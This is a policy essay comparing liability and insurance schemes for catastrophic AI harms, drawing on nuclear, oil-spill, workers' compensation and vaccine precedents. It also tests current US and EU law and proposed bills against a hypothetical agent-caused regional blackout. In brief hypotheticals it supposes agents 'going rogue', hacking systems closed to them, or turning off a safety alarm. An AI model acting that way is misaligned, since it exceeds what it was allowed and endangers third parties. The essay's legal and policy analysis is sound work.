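Even an $80 billion scheme would cover little of a disaster costing $1 trillion. In his essay for Noema, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the developer has no financial reason to care whether the system kills one million people or two million.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government act as the insurer and charge developers in advance. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a certain level of computing power, based on the estimated risk. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and other arrangements cover the first $80 billion. The fee would be $920 million, which is the expected loss on the remaining $920 billion. Safeguards that halved the chance of disaster would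 save the developer $460 million.

Trout proposes estimating the 0.1 percent through regular surveys of experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30 percent of the experts say that a disaster is likelier than 1 in 1,000, but the group's average prediction was that only 15 percent would say so, that answer earns the bonus. People who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than other people do, so an honest answer has the best chance of earning the bonus.

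Developers would still want to report low risks to reduce their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee, but the developer could then exaggerate the danger to raise its competitors' fees. He would also survey far more independent experts than developers, and fine anyone who colluded. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing. These measures might work against dishonest answers, but they can't show whether the whole profession is wrong about a disaster that has never happened.

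The government would spend some of the fees on safety research, adding more money to projects that several developers funded. Under the formula Trout recommends, if four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would add $12 million. If one developer gave the whole $4 million, the government would add nothing. The formula favors research useful to the whole industry over research that helps one company.

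Weil would use punitive damages instead. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $50 million accident that shows how it might have caused something far worse. It also has a 0.01 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $100 million. The developer could never pay for such a disaster. But if a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, the developer has a 1 percent chance of paying that amount. This expected cost is also $100 million, so the developer has a reason to prevent the disaster.

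A $10 billion punitive award would face a legal problem because it is 200 times the harm in the case. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. At nine times the compensation, the court could add only $450 million, which would reduce the developer's expected cost from $100 million to $4.5 million. Weil could answer that courts may consider the harm a defendant's conduct might have caused. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred the use of punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case, and nearly all the victims of his imagined disaster would be outside it.

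Trout also objects that small accidents that reveal the risk of a much larger one may be hard to find, that juries would estimate that risk inconsistently, and that developers might spend their money on lawyers instead of safeguards. The method also runs into the judgment-proof problem if these small accidents are rare. If the smaller accident had a 0.1 percent chance of happening, the award would have to be $100 billion to have the same effect, which is more than the developer in the opening example could pay.

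Fees are the better approach in principle, because they don't depend on a warning accident happening and then reaching a jury. But they need a new federal program, while a court could in theory adopt Weil's proposal now. A legislature could also set fixed penalties for the near misses that an agency identifies, so juries wouldn't have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. It would have to reduce the penalty substantially for prompt reporting, or developers would have a new reason to hide the incidents that regulators most need to know about.

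For a disaster that killed everyone, the fee would be a tax in effect, since nobody would be left to claim or pay compensation. It could still discourage a developer from a dangerous training run. But if the government thought a run had a serious chance of causing human extinction, it should forbid the run instead of charging for it.

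## How similar rules have worked in other industries

Legislatures have made one party pay, regardless of fault, for reactor accidents, injuries at work and oil spills, and have set up a no-fault fund for vaccine injuries. Some of these schemes are more than a century old. Their records show how reliably victims were compensated and, less clearly, whether companies took more care.

### Three Mile Island

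Insurers quickly paid the first victims of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Price-Anderson Act*, their representatives reached Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, the day after the accident and opened a claims office two days later. They paid almost $12,000 on the office's first day, and by April 2, five days after the accident, they had advanced money to 2,400 people. In all, they paid about $1.2 million to 3,170 people who had left their homes and $92,000 in lost wages to 636 people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that some families later returned money they hadn't spent.

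Other claims took longer to resolve. In September 1981, the insurers agreed to pay $20 million for economic losses within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million for a public health fund. In 2003, a federal appeals court dismissed the cases of about 2,000 people who blamed the accident for their illnesses. According to NEI, the nuclear industry's trade association, the court found no evidence that they had received enough radiation to make them ill. Even under strict liability, they would have had to prove that the accident caused their illnesses.

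Having one policy for everyone didn't make the disputes cheap. By 1997, the insurers had spent $42 million on settlements and $28 million, or 40 percent of the total, on expenses.

All the money paid out after the Three Mile Island accident came from the plant's first layer of insurance, which then stood at $140 million. The Congressional Research Service notes that no American nuclear accident has ever required more than that layer. Three Mile Island is good evidence that a prepared insurer can pay thousands of small claims within days, but it does not show that the industry-wide charge would work, because no accident has ever triggered it.

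### Fukushima

Japan's nuclear liability law is closer to Trout's rule than the American one is. It is strict and exclusive but has no cap, as Judge Torruella explains in *Imamura v. General Electric Company* (2020). The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) operated the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where a tsunami disabled the cooling systems in March 2011. Three reactors melted down, and explosions spread radioactive material over the surrounding area.

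The law had required TEPCO to arrange ¥120 billion of cover through private insurance and a government indemnity. By April 2025 it had paid ¥11.55 trillion, nearly a hundred times that amount, according to TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025). About two-thirds went to businesses and other organizations, a category that includes decontamination costs. Most of the rest went to individuals in the affected areas, and ¥447 billion went to people claiming losses from voluntary evacuation.

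Victims can claim from TEPCO directly, use a free mediation service, or sue. TEPCO had received more than two million direct claims by 2019, and it calculates most payments using standard formulas based on government guidelines. Mediators had resolved 23,363 cases by February 2019, 81 percent by settlement. Lawsuits have been much slower. In September 2026, more than fifteen years after the accident, a court in Osaka ordered TEPCO to pay about ¥90 million to 103 of 221 plaintiffs, according to Adnkronos' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). The average award was less than ¥900,000 (under $6,000).

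TEPCO could not have paid these sums itself. The law obliges the government to give an operator whatever help it needs to compensate victims, so the government created a fund backed by state bonds. TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026) shows that by August 2026 the company had received ¥188.9 billion under the indemnity and over ¥11.55 trillion in grants from the fund, and was on its 172nd request for money. Nikkei Asian Review's *Tepco to remain a ward of the state for at least 3 more years* (2017) reports that the fund also bought a 50.1 percent stake in the company for ¥1 trillion in July 2012. TEPCO's *Stock Information* shows that the fund still held more than half the shares in March 2024.

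The government expects to recover its money slowly, and mostly from sources other than TEPCO's repayments. Claims Journal (2022) reports that the government raised the fund's limit from ¥9 trillion to ¥13.5 trillion and cut TEPCO's required repayments from ¥70 billion a year to ¥40 billion. At that rate, TEPCO alone would need almost three centuries to repay the money. The rest is to come from selling the company's shares and from electricity bills across Japan, while taxpayers cover the interest, according to *Study: Interest on TEPCO loans to cost taxpayers 218 billion yen*. In November 2026, Japan's Board of Audit estimated that the government would recover its money in fiscal 2050 at the earliest, or fifteen years later if TEPCO's share price didn't rise (日本時事新聞, 2026).

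Unlimited liability therefore worked well for victims, but only because the state backed it. The compensation comes to about $80 billion at 2022 exchange rates. The roughly $16 billion available under the Price-Anderson Act would have covered a fifth of that.

Unlimited strict liability did not make TEPCO careful enough. The company had faced it since building the plant, yet an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament found that TEPCO had overlooked new research on tsunamis and failed to prepare for severe accidents as international standards required. We can't tell from one accident how much less careful TEPCO might have been under another rule. But TEPCO faced the judgment-proof problem, and the law's promise of a rescue made that problem worse. Its leaders have so far escaped personal liability. In 2022 a court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO ¥13 trillion in a shareholder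 lawsuit, but the Tokyo High Court reversed that decision in 2025 because it thought the executives could not have predicted so large a tsunami.

The law's exclusivity held in both Japanese and American courts. In 2016, a Japanese court rejected a suit by about 3,800 people against General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors. The plaintiffs wanted mostly symbolic damages, according to Business Standard's *Fukushima reactor makers not liable* (2016). American sailors who had taken part in the relief effort sued TEPCO and General Electric in California and also lost, according to JURIST's *Federal appeals court upholds dismissal of Fukushima nuclear disaster claims* (2020). The American Society of International Law explains that the court weighed Japan's interest in having its law applied against California's, and chose Japan's law.

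In the case before Judge Torruella, residents and businesses alleged that General Electric had lowered a natural cliff at the site by more than sixty feet to save money, and had put emergency generators in basements without flood protection. The appeals court upheld the dismissal without deciding whether these allegations were true. It held that Japan was an adequate place to sue because the plaintiffs could get compensation there from TEPCO.

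So no court has decided whether the reactors' designer was partly to blame. Japan's parliamentary commission partly made up for this by holding 900 hours of hearings and interviewing more than a thousand people. An AI statute that bars suits against integrators and suppliers should likewise provide for a public inquiry that can demand their records, because those records will no longer come out at trial.

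### What the American cap is worth to the industry

A liability cap is a subsidy, because the operator doesn't have to insure against losses above the cap. Economists' estimates of this subsidy for American reactors differ enormously.

| Estimate | Method | Subsidy per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, 1990 | Extrapolated from insurance premiums | $60 million before 1982, $22 million after 1988 |
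| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, 1998 | The same method, with the insurance terms corrected | A quarter to a tenth of the 1990 figures |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2008 | Engineering studies of possible accidents | $600,000 |

*Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1990) estimates the expected losses from nuclear accidents above the liability cap. It fits a curve to the premiums insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover, which indicate how likely insurers thought small and medium losses were, and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. The expected losses above the cap fell from $60 million to $22 million because Congress raised the cap from $560 million to about $7 billion in 1988.

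Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit: Comment*, found that the earlier paper misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. That would reduce the $22 million estimate to $2.2–5.5 million.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) based its estimate on studies of two plants rather than on premiums. It took the probability of a fatal accident from a study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and the injuries and property damage from a study of the Limerick plant near Philadelphia. It concluded that a reactor would cause about $500 billion of damage three times in every 100 million years, which it said averages $600,000 a year. But $500 billion at that frequency averages $15,000 a year, so either the published frequency is wrong or the $600,000 includes something the CBO didn't explain. The CBO added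 that even a subsidy ten times larger would change the cost of nuclear electricity by only 1 percent.

The gap remains because there have been too few accidents to test the estimates. If a $500 billion accident happens once in a million reactor-years, a $10 billion liability cap is worth $490,000 a year per reactor to its operator, or $4.9 million if the accident happens once in 100,000. American reactors have run for only a few thousand reactor-years in total, so their record is consistent with either accident rate.

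Heyes later warned readers not to trust either academic estimate, and he didn't believe his own was closer to the truth than the one he had corrected. In Regulation (2002), he pointed out that the method works only if someone at the insurance company knows the true risk and has set the premium accordingly. He thought nobody knew the true risk, and called this "symmetric ignorance."

Insurers know even less about frontier models than about reactors, so the 6 to 10 percent they quoted to Trout is a poor measure of the real danger. A legislature can reasonably cap AI developers' liability, but it shouldn't expect anyone to know what the cap will cost the public.

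### Insurers, industry inspectors and the regulator

American nuclear plants became much more reliable after Three Mile Island. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and less than one a year by the late 1990s. Trout's hopes for AI insurers depend partly on how much of this improvement came from insurers and the industry itself.

US nuclear utilities founded their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in December 1979. Its teams visit each plant every couple of years, grade it, and report to the utility's chief executive. The next year the utilities set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that covers damage to their plants. The mutual has used the inspectorate's grades in setting premiums, so a poor inspection raises a utility's insurance bill and embarrasses it in front of its peers.

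But the government acted at the same time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes sweeping changes to operator training, emergency planning, control-room design and radiation protection, along with tighter oversight. Every plant faced the new inspectors, the new insurer and the stricter regulator at once, so we can't separate their effects by comparing plants.

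The best-known case suggests that the inspectorate needed the regulator. In the 1980s, the inspectorate's teams repeatedly criticized the management of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but little changed. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The inspectorate then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and top executives left. In his 1994 history of the inspectorate, *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees treats the threat of government action as an important source of the inspectorate's power.

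Liability to outsiders probably had a smaller role than either. Even when liability is capped, an operator has reason to consider the hazards of its own plant, because it stands to lose the plant. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S.* (2016) therefore goes too far in arguing that pooling every operator's risk under one cap removes that reason. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, about fourteen times what the insurers spent on outsiders' claims. A 2014 study by economist Catherine Hausman also suggests that operators respond to their own losses. She compared reactors that utilities had sold to independent power companies with reactors they had kept. The new owners lost more money whenever a reactor stood idle, and she found no decline in safety after the sales and some signs of improvement.

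Unlike a nuclear utility, an AI developer has no plant to lose in a disaster that harms only strangers. An AI inspectorate would also find it harder to get companies to share their mistakes, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. In 1979 most utilities were regional monopolies, so one in Ohio could explain its mistakes to one in Georgia without helping a competitor.

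### Workers' compensation

American states began to adopt workers' compensation in the 1910s. Under these laws, an employer pays set benefits for injuries at work regardless of fault, and in return the worker can't sue the employer. Economic historians Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor estimated that the change raised the average worker's compensation after an accident by 75 to 200 percent. They also found that nonunion workers paid for much of this increase through lower wages. An AI developer pays no wages to third parties, so it can't offset their compensation this way, which makes the benefit to them easier to see.

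The effect on safety varied by industry. In a 1976 study, James Chelius compared deaths from machinery across states in the early twentieth century, before and after they replaced negligence liability with workers' compensation, and found that the death rate fell. Fishback made a similar comparison for coal mining in a 1987 article and found that fatal accidents increased.

Fishback's explanation was that factory owners could fit guards to machines, but mine owners could do less about the main dangers. Miners worked in small, scattered groups, earned their pay by the ton and often decided for themselves when to stop and prop up the roof. Supervising them would have cost mine owners more than paying for the extra accidents. Miners also had a little less reason to be careful once their families could count on benefits.

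For AI, strict liability should work best where the developer controls the precaution, as the factory owner did, and worst where thousands of integrators and deployers make the important decisions without the developer seeing them. Bystanders, unlike the miners, can't affect the risk much and won't become careless because they might be compensated.

A more recent estimate looks much more favorable. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi used data from the early 1980s to compare death rates among workers entitled to different benefits because of their state and wages. They calculated that without workers' compensation, deaths at work would be roughly a fifth to a third higher. But their comparison assumes that nothing, not even negligence lawsuits, would replace the system. It therefore supports making employers pay something, which nobody in the debate over AI disputes, but doesn't show that strict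 liability works better than negligence.

How insurers set premiums also matters. Large employers' premiums depend heavily on their own claims, while small employers mostly pay the average rate for their industry. In a 1985 study of manufacturing, John Ruser found that more generous benefits led to more reported injuries, but that the increase was smaller where premiums depended more on a firm's own claims.

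Workers' compensation is a poor precedent for shielding everyone in the supply chain except the AI developer from lawsuits. It shields the employer, who pays the compensation, but a worker who loses a hand in a badly designed press can still sue the manufacturer. Workers' compensation paid little for diseases that appeared decades after exposure, because workers struggled to prove which workplace had made them ill. Many people with asbestos diseases therefore sued the companies that had made the asbestos. An AI statute that barred suits against other companies would leave victims whose injuries are hard to trace with no one else to sue.

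### Oil tankers

The 1969 oil spill convention makes a tanker's owner strictly liable up to a cap and requires the owner to carry insurance. A separate international fund, financed by companies that receive oil, pays for losses above the owner's cap, up to a cap of its own.

The *Erika*, which broke up off Brittany in December 1999, tested both layers. Because claims might exceed the money available, the fund at first paid claimants only half of what it had agreed they were owed. It could eventually pay them in full because the French government and Total, the oil company that had chartered the ship, agreed to be paid last.

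Total, the charterer, also had to pay. The convention protects charterers unless they were reckless, and in 2012 France's highest court found that Total had been reckless in checking the condition of the aging ship. If a developer runs out of money after an AI disaster, courts will be tempted to do the same to a careless cloud company or customer worth billions. An insurer that sells those companies cheap policies because the statute protects them would risk having to cover such a judgment.

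Large tanker spills, those of more than 700 tonnes, fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s, according to the industry's pollution federation. Liability probably contributed, but governments also imposed stricter rules on ship design, crew training and inspection in ports. After the *Exxon Valdez* disaster, for example, Congress required double hulls in 1990 instead of relying on liability to persuade shipowners to buy them. In a 2011 study of accidents recorded by the U.S. Coast Guard, Tsz Leung Yip, Wayne Talley and Di Jin found that a double hull reduced the average amount of oil spilled by 62 percent for tankers and 20 percent for barges.

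The same 1990 law also required shipowners to prove that they could pay for a spill, and let states impose liability above the federal cap. The mutual insurers that covered most of the world's tankers refused to provide the required guarantees, and shipping companies warned that oil deliveries to the United States might stop. When the requirement took effect in 1994, new specialist insurers offered the guarantees and oil deliveries continued. Warnings that nobody will insure frontier AI may also prove exaggerated, though the maximum loss from a tanker is much easier to estimate.

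### Vaccine injuries

American vaccine makers faced many lawsuits in the early 1980s, mostly over the whooping cough component of a combined childhood vaccine. The price of that vaccine rose from well under a dollar to more than $11 a dose, and some manufacturers stopped selling it. Economist Richard Manning attributed most of the increase to liability costs. In 1986 Congress created a compensation program, funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease it protects against. Injured people must apply to the program before they can sue a manufacturer, and in 2011 the Supreme Court held that they cannot sue over a vaccine's design at all.

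By 2025 the program had paid a total of more than $5 billion to about 12,000 people. Congress wanted claims decided within 240 days, but the Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years.

Vaccine injury claims move fastest when they match an official table, which lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon after vaccination they must appear. If a claim matches, the program presumes that the vaccine caused the injury. An AI statute could use a similar table. For example, it could presume that a model caused a leak if the model had turned off a safety alarm within the previous day. But an AI table would be harder to write. Health officials can study millions of vaccinated people to decide what to list, while an AI agency would have few incidents to learn from, and each new model might fail in new ways.

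The vaccine compensation program kept manufacturers in the market, which is the best evidence for Ramakrishnan's worry about products whose makers don't collect all the benefits. But it gives them almost no financial reason to make vaccines safer, because the tax is the same for a safe vaccine as for a riskier one. A safer whooping cough vaccine still replaced the old one in the 1990s, after years of government research and regulatory review. Congress could accept weak liability because the Food and Drug Administration must approve every vaccine before anyone can sell it.

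### Strict liability without exclusivity

Environmental law provides the best evidence on strict liability itself, because American states adopted it at different times. Anna Alberini and David Austin compared toxic spills in the late 1980s and early 1990s across states, some of which had made polluters strictly liable for cleanup costs. In their 1999 article, they found fewer spills of some chemicals under strict liability and no clear effect on others. In a later article, they found signs that smaller firms were doing more of the risky work in states with strict liability.

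In 1990, Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins reported the same kind of shift on a larger scale. They compared the growth in the number of small companies between 1967 and 1980 across industries that exposed workers to different levels of hazardous substances. They concluded that efforts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20 percent. A large company can contract out dangerous work to a small one, which goes bankrupt if the victims sue. The dangerous work continues, often with less money for safety.

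For now, a developer cannot move the training of a frontier model to a company with ten employees and no assets. But it could put a risky product into a thinly funded subsidiary, or license a model to a start-up that removes the model's safeguards and sells it to customers the developer would rather not serve. A rule with a computing threshold would encourage these arrangements.

Requiring companies to prove that they can pay seems to help. In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds to cover the cost of closing their wells. Judson Boomhower found that about 6 percent of producers left the industry almost immediately. They were mostly small and tended to have poor environmental records. Larger companies took over many of their wells, and groundwater contamination became less common.

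Another study suggests that insurance does more to prevent harm when riskier customers pay more for it. Until 1995, a Michigan state fund paid for leaks from underground fuel tanks and charged owners a flat fee, however old their tanks were. After the fund closed, owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for old tanks and for tanks without leak detectors. Haitao Yin, Alex Pfaff and Howard Kunreuther compared Michigan with neighboring Illinois, which kept its public fund, and found that the change reduced leaks by more than 20 percent.

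This is the most encouraging result for Trout, because private insurers prevented accidents by basing their prices on risk. Those prices depended on knowing which tanks were likely to leak. Insurers knew this because thousands of tanks had already leaked, and an inspector could check a tank's age and materials in an afternoon. Insurers can't yet do an equivalent check to establish that one frontier model is half as likely as another to cause a catastrophe.

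### What transfers to AI

The payment methods transfer most easily. An insurer could open a claims office within days of an AI accident, pay emergency expenses before deciding who was responsible, and use published formulas for common losses. But nuclear claims offices rely heavily on location. Japanese officials could decide who qualified for many payments based on where people had lived, because the plant was in one place. Copies of a model run on computers around the world, and victims of the same fault might have nothing in common except a supplier they had never heard of, so the claims office would need the developer's logs to identify them.

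Exclusivity is also easier to enforce when the accident happens at a fixed site. American judges deferred to Japanese law because the plant, the operator and most of the victims were in Japan. A cyberattack can injure people in many countries at once, and each country's courts would have a good reason to apply their own law.

Engineers understand how a reactor melts down and can calculate how far the radiation will travel, yet subsidy estimates based on their evidence differ by a factor of almost forty. Frontier models fail in ways that surprise their developers. A legislature should therefore trust risk-based premiums for AI less than the Michigan study suggests, and make sure developers keep large sums of their own money at stake.

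There is almost no evidence on deliberate misuse. The nuclear, tanker and vaccine schemes have paid for accidents and side effects, but not for a mass attack by outsiders. Workers' compensation is a partial exception, because its insurers could not exclude terrorism and paid more than $1 billion for employees killed or injured on September 11, 2001. A no-fault scheme can therefore compensate the victims of an attack, but this case is little evidence about prevention, since no employer could have stopped the hijackers. An AI developer can sometimes stop an attacker by refusing a request or closing an account.

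Finally, the schemes with the best safety records operated alongside strong regulators. Reactors need licenses, tankers need certificates, and vaccines need approval, while the United States mostly asks frontier developers to publish plans and report incidents. The comparisons that come closest to isolating the effects of liability and insurance, which cover spills, wells and fuel tanks, found real but uneven improvements. A legislature that adopts the nuclear industry's liability rule without a comparable licensing system should expect results closer to these than to the nuclear industry's safety record.

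## Testing current law and current bills on one incident

Suppose a small integrator builds an agent on a frontier model and sells it to a region's electric utility. One January, the agent disrupts the power network and, as a result, the region's hospitals for three days. Patients die, pipes freeze and most businesses close. Third parties lose $6 billion.

| Loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| 40 deaths, at $10m each | $0.4bn |
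| Damage to homes and household goods | $0.3bn |
| Damage to property of hospitals and businesses | $1.3bn |
| Lost business at companies that had no power | $2.5bn |
| Lost business at companies elsewhere that depend on them | $1.5bn |

The integrator has $50 million, including its insurance. The developer can pay the full $6 billion unless the example says otherwise. (The utility's own losses are a matter for its contract with the integrator.)

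### American negligence law

The families would probably sue the developer, the integrator and the utility together, and they would have to prove that each one failed to take reasonable care. The integrator's failure is likely to be the easiest to show because it decided what the agent could control. The developer will point this out and add that nobody told it the model would help run a power network. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't remove the risk that agents pose to third parties.

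The utility may have special protection. A tenant who fell on his building's dark stairs during the 1977 New York blackout sued Consolidated Edison, which had been grossly negligent. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court ruled against him because his landlord bought the electricity for the stairs. The court wanted to limit the utility's liability. Hospital patients don't buy the hospital's electricity either, so their families could lose for the same reason.

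Businesses would do worse than families. When a gas leak at Aliso Canyon drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles in 2015, local shops lost customers and income. California's supreme court held in 2019 that the shops could not recover the lost income by suing for negligence, since the leak had not injured anyone there or damaged their property. A restaurant whose frozen food spoiled might recover the value of the food and some lost profit, but courts would deny recovery for most of the $4 billion. That leaves about $2 billion in losses from deaths and property damage.

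If a jury finds the developer negligent in a state with joint and several liability, victims can collect the whole $2 billion from it. If the jury blames only the integrator, the victims share $50 million, or 2.5 percent of the total. With a 40 percent chance of proving the developer's fault, their expected recovery is about $830 million.

In a state with several liability, the result depends on how the jury divides the blame. If it assigns 30 percent to the developer, 50 percent to the integrator and 20 percent to the utility, the developer pays $600 million and the utility pays $400 million. The integrator owes $1 billion but can pay only $50 million, so victims receive $1.05 billion.

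### The European directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. An agent already on sale by then stays under the 1985 rules unless someone later modifies it substantially. Those rules never made clear whether software was a product. The revised directive defines software as a product, including AI that runs on the developer's own servers.

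The families could claim from the integrator, as the agent's manufacturer, and also from the developer if the model was a defective component. Each would then owe the full amount. The families would have to prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, but not that anyone was careless. Courts presume a defect if a product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if the defendant fails to disclose evidence when ordered to. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume a defect or causation that the claimant has shown to be likely.

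The developer owes nothing if the defect came from the way the integrator designed the agent, or if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Countries can exclude the second defense for some products. Where it is available, it protects developers whose frontier models fail in completely new ways, so the Directive is less strict toward developers than it first appears.

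The families' larger problem is that the Directive covers few losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, lost personal data, and damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work. These losses make up $700 million of the $6 billion. Victims can collect all $700 million if the developer is liable, but only 7% of it if the integrator alone is liable.

Hospitals and businesses have to rely on national law, which varies. French courts compensate lost profits much more readily than German ones. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped these claimants by letting courts order disclosure and presume causation in lawsuits based on fault, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

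### The ARCH Act and an exclusive rule

The incident would qualify under the ARCH Act. Forty deaths fall short of the Act's threshold of one hundred, but the property damage exceeds $1 billion and the blackout disrupted critical infrastructure. Victims would have to prove only that the model caused their losses. They could also sue the integrator and the utility for negligence.

The Act doesn't settle whether the developer must pay for the $4 billion of lost business. It makes developers liable for "all catastrophic harm", which businesses would argue includes their losses. The developer would answer that the Act relies on the common law of abnormally dangerous activities, under which strict liability normally extends only to physical harm. Victims would therefore receive either $2 billion or $6 billion, depending on how a court read that phrase.

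The state's attorney general could also seek civil penalties. Tsalidis limits these to $5 million per violation but removes the limit when the harm involves critical infrastructure. If the developer can't pay everyone, a large penalty could leave less for the victims, so the Act should require that victims be paid first.

A strict, exclusive rule with a $5 billion cap would give victims the same simple case against the developer and bar their claims against the integrator and the utility. If all $6 billion counted, everyone would receive 83 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $10 million claim would get $8.3 million. In a negligence suit with a 40 percent chance of success against the developer, the same family could expect about $4.2 million.

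| | Who is sued | What victims prove | Losses that count | What victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US negligence law | Developer, integrator, utility | Carelessness and causation | Deaths and property, $2bn | $2bn if the developer is liable; $50m if only the integrator is |
| EU directive | Integrator and developer | A defect and causation | Deaths and household property, $0.7bn | $0.7bn if the developer is liable; $50m if only the integrator is |
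| ARCH Act | Developer; others for negligence | Causation | $2bn, or $6bn with lost business | $2bn or $6bn |
| Exclusive rule, $5bn cap | Developer only | Causation | All $6bn | $5bn |

Most of the difference between these results comes from claims for lost business, which also use up much of the capped fund. If every claim shrinks by the same proportion, the families of the dead lose $67 million so that businesses can recover more. The 1997 version of the Vienna Convention on nuclear accidents avoids this by paying claims for death and injury first. If the AI statute put deaths first and property second, both groups would be paid in full, and businesses would share the remaining $3 billion and recover 75 cents on the dollar.

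Limiting business claims to the loss of use of property, as nuclear regulations do, would exclude the $1.5 billion lost by companies elsewhere, so the fund could pay the remaining $4.5 billion in full. That might be better than a higher cap, which would make the insurance harder to buy.

The insurance requirement becomes essential if the developer has only $1 billion. Under the ARCH Act, victims would collect that $1 billion and could still sue the utility. Under an exclusive rule with $5 billion of compulsory insurance, they would collect $5 billion. Under an exclusive rule without compulsory insurance, they would collect $1 billion and have nobody else to sue, which is the worst of these results.

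The same sums affect how much a developer gains from preventing the incident. If the incident has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, a solvent developer would save $50 million a year by preventing it under the exclusive rule, and $20 million or $60 million under the ARCH Act. Under negligence, it would save about $8 million if it had a 40 percent chance of losing in court. Society would save somewhat less than $60 million, because some of the lost sales would only move to another week or shop. A rule that excludes part of the lost business may therefore still give developers about the right incentive.

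### Bills that would make developers easier to sue

The Trump administration would rather rely on existing law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks think existing law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that it may be too weak, and that few precedents show who pays when an agent causes harm or how careful a developer has to be.

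Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill on hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an agent's operator would be liable if it knew the agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both could face criminal charges as well as lawsuits.

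This is a fault-based rule. Before introducing the bill, Hawley spoke of liability for "reckless" design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill's requirement of reasonable safeguards is closer to ordinary negligence, which would be easier for victims to prove than recklessness, but they would still need to show what the developer should have done.

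The bill might not cover the blackout. Victims could call it hacking if the agent broke into systems that the utility had closed to it, but probably not if the agent only misused controls that the utility had given it. When the law does apply, it can be generous to businesses, since the existing statute counts revenue lost to an interruption of service. But Congress wrote that provision for the owners of hacked computers, and a court might not extend it to a shop that lost power.

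Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft on October 7, 2026. Targeted News Service gives its full name as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them. It is the federal proposal closest in subject to Trout's rule, because it starts from the third party's claim against the developer. But a law could make suing easier without removing the fault requirement, for example by presuming negligence or improving access to logs.

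The AI LEAD Act, which Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced with Hawley in September 2025, would create a federal version of products liability for AI. Developers would be liable for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, and defects that made it unreasonably dangerous. The bill defines a claimant as "any person" who brings a liability action, so bystanders could sue. Independent senator Angus King and Democratic senator Peter Welch have since cosponsored it, PolicyRisk reports.

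Part of the Act imposes strict liability, but victims would still have to prove a defect. They usually do this by describing a safer design the company could have used. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes an alternative to this proof for designs that are "manifestly unreasonable". Courts could also infer a defect from some incidents. That might be enough for the families, because a system that manages electricity shouldn't black out a region. The developer would reply that the defect was in the agent, not the model.

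The Act also contains a mild form of channeling. A deployer can ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). In the blackout, the utility could probably leave the case this way unless it had modified or misused the agent. The integrator probably couldn't, because the Senate Judiciary Committee summary defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system, which includes a company that writes an agent. So the families could sue two developers, one of which could pay less than 1 percent of the losses.

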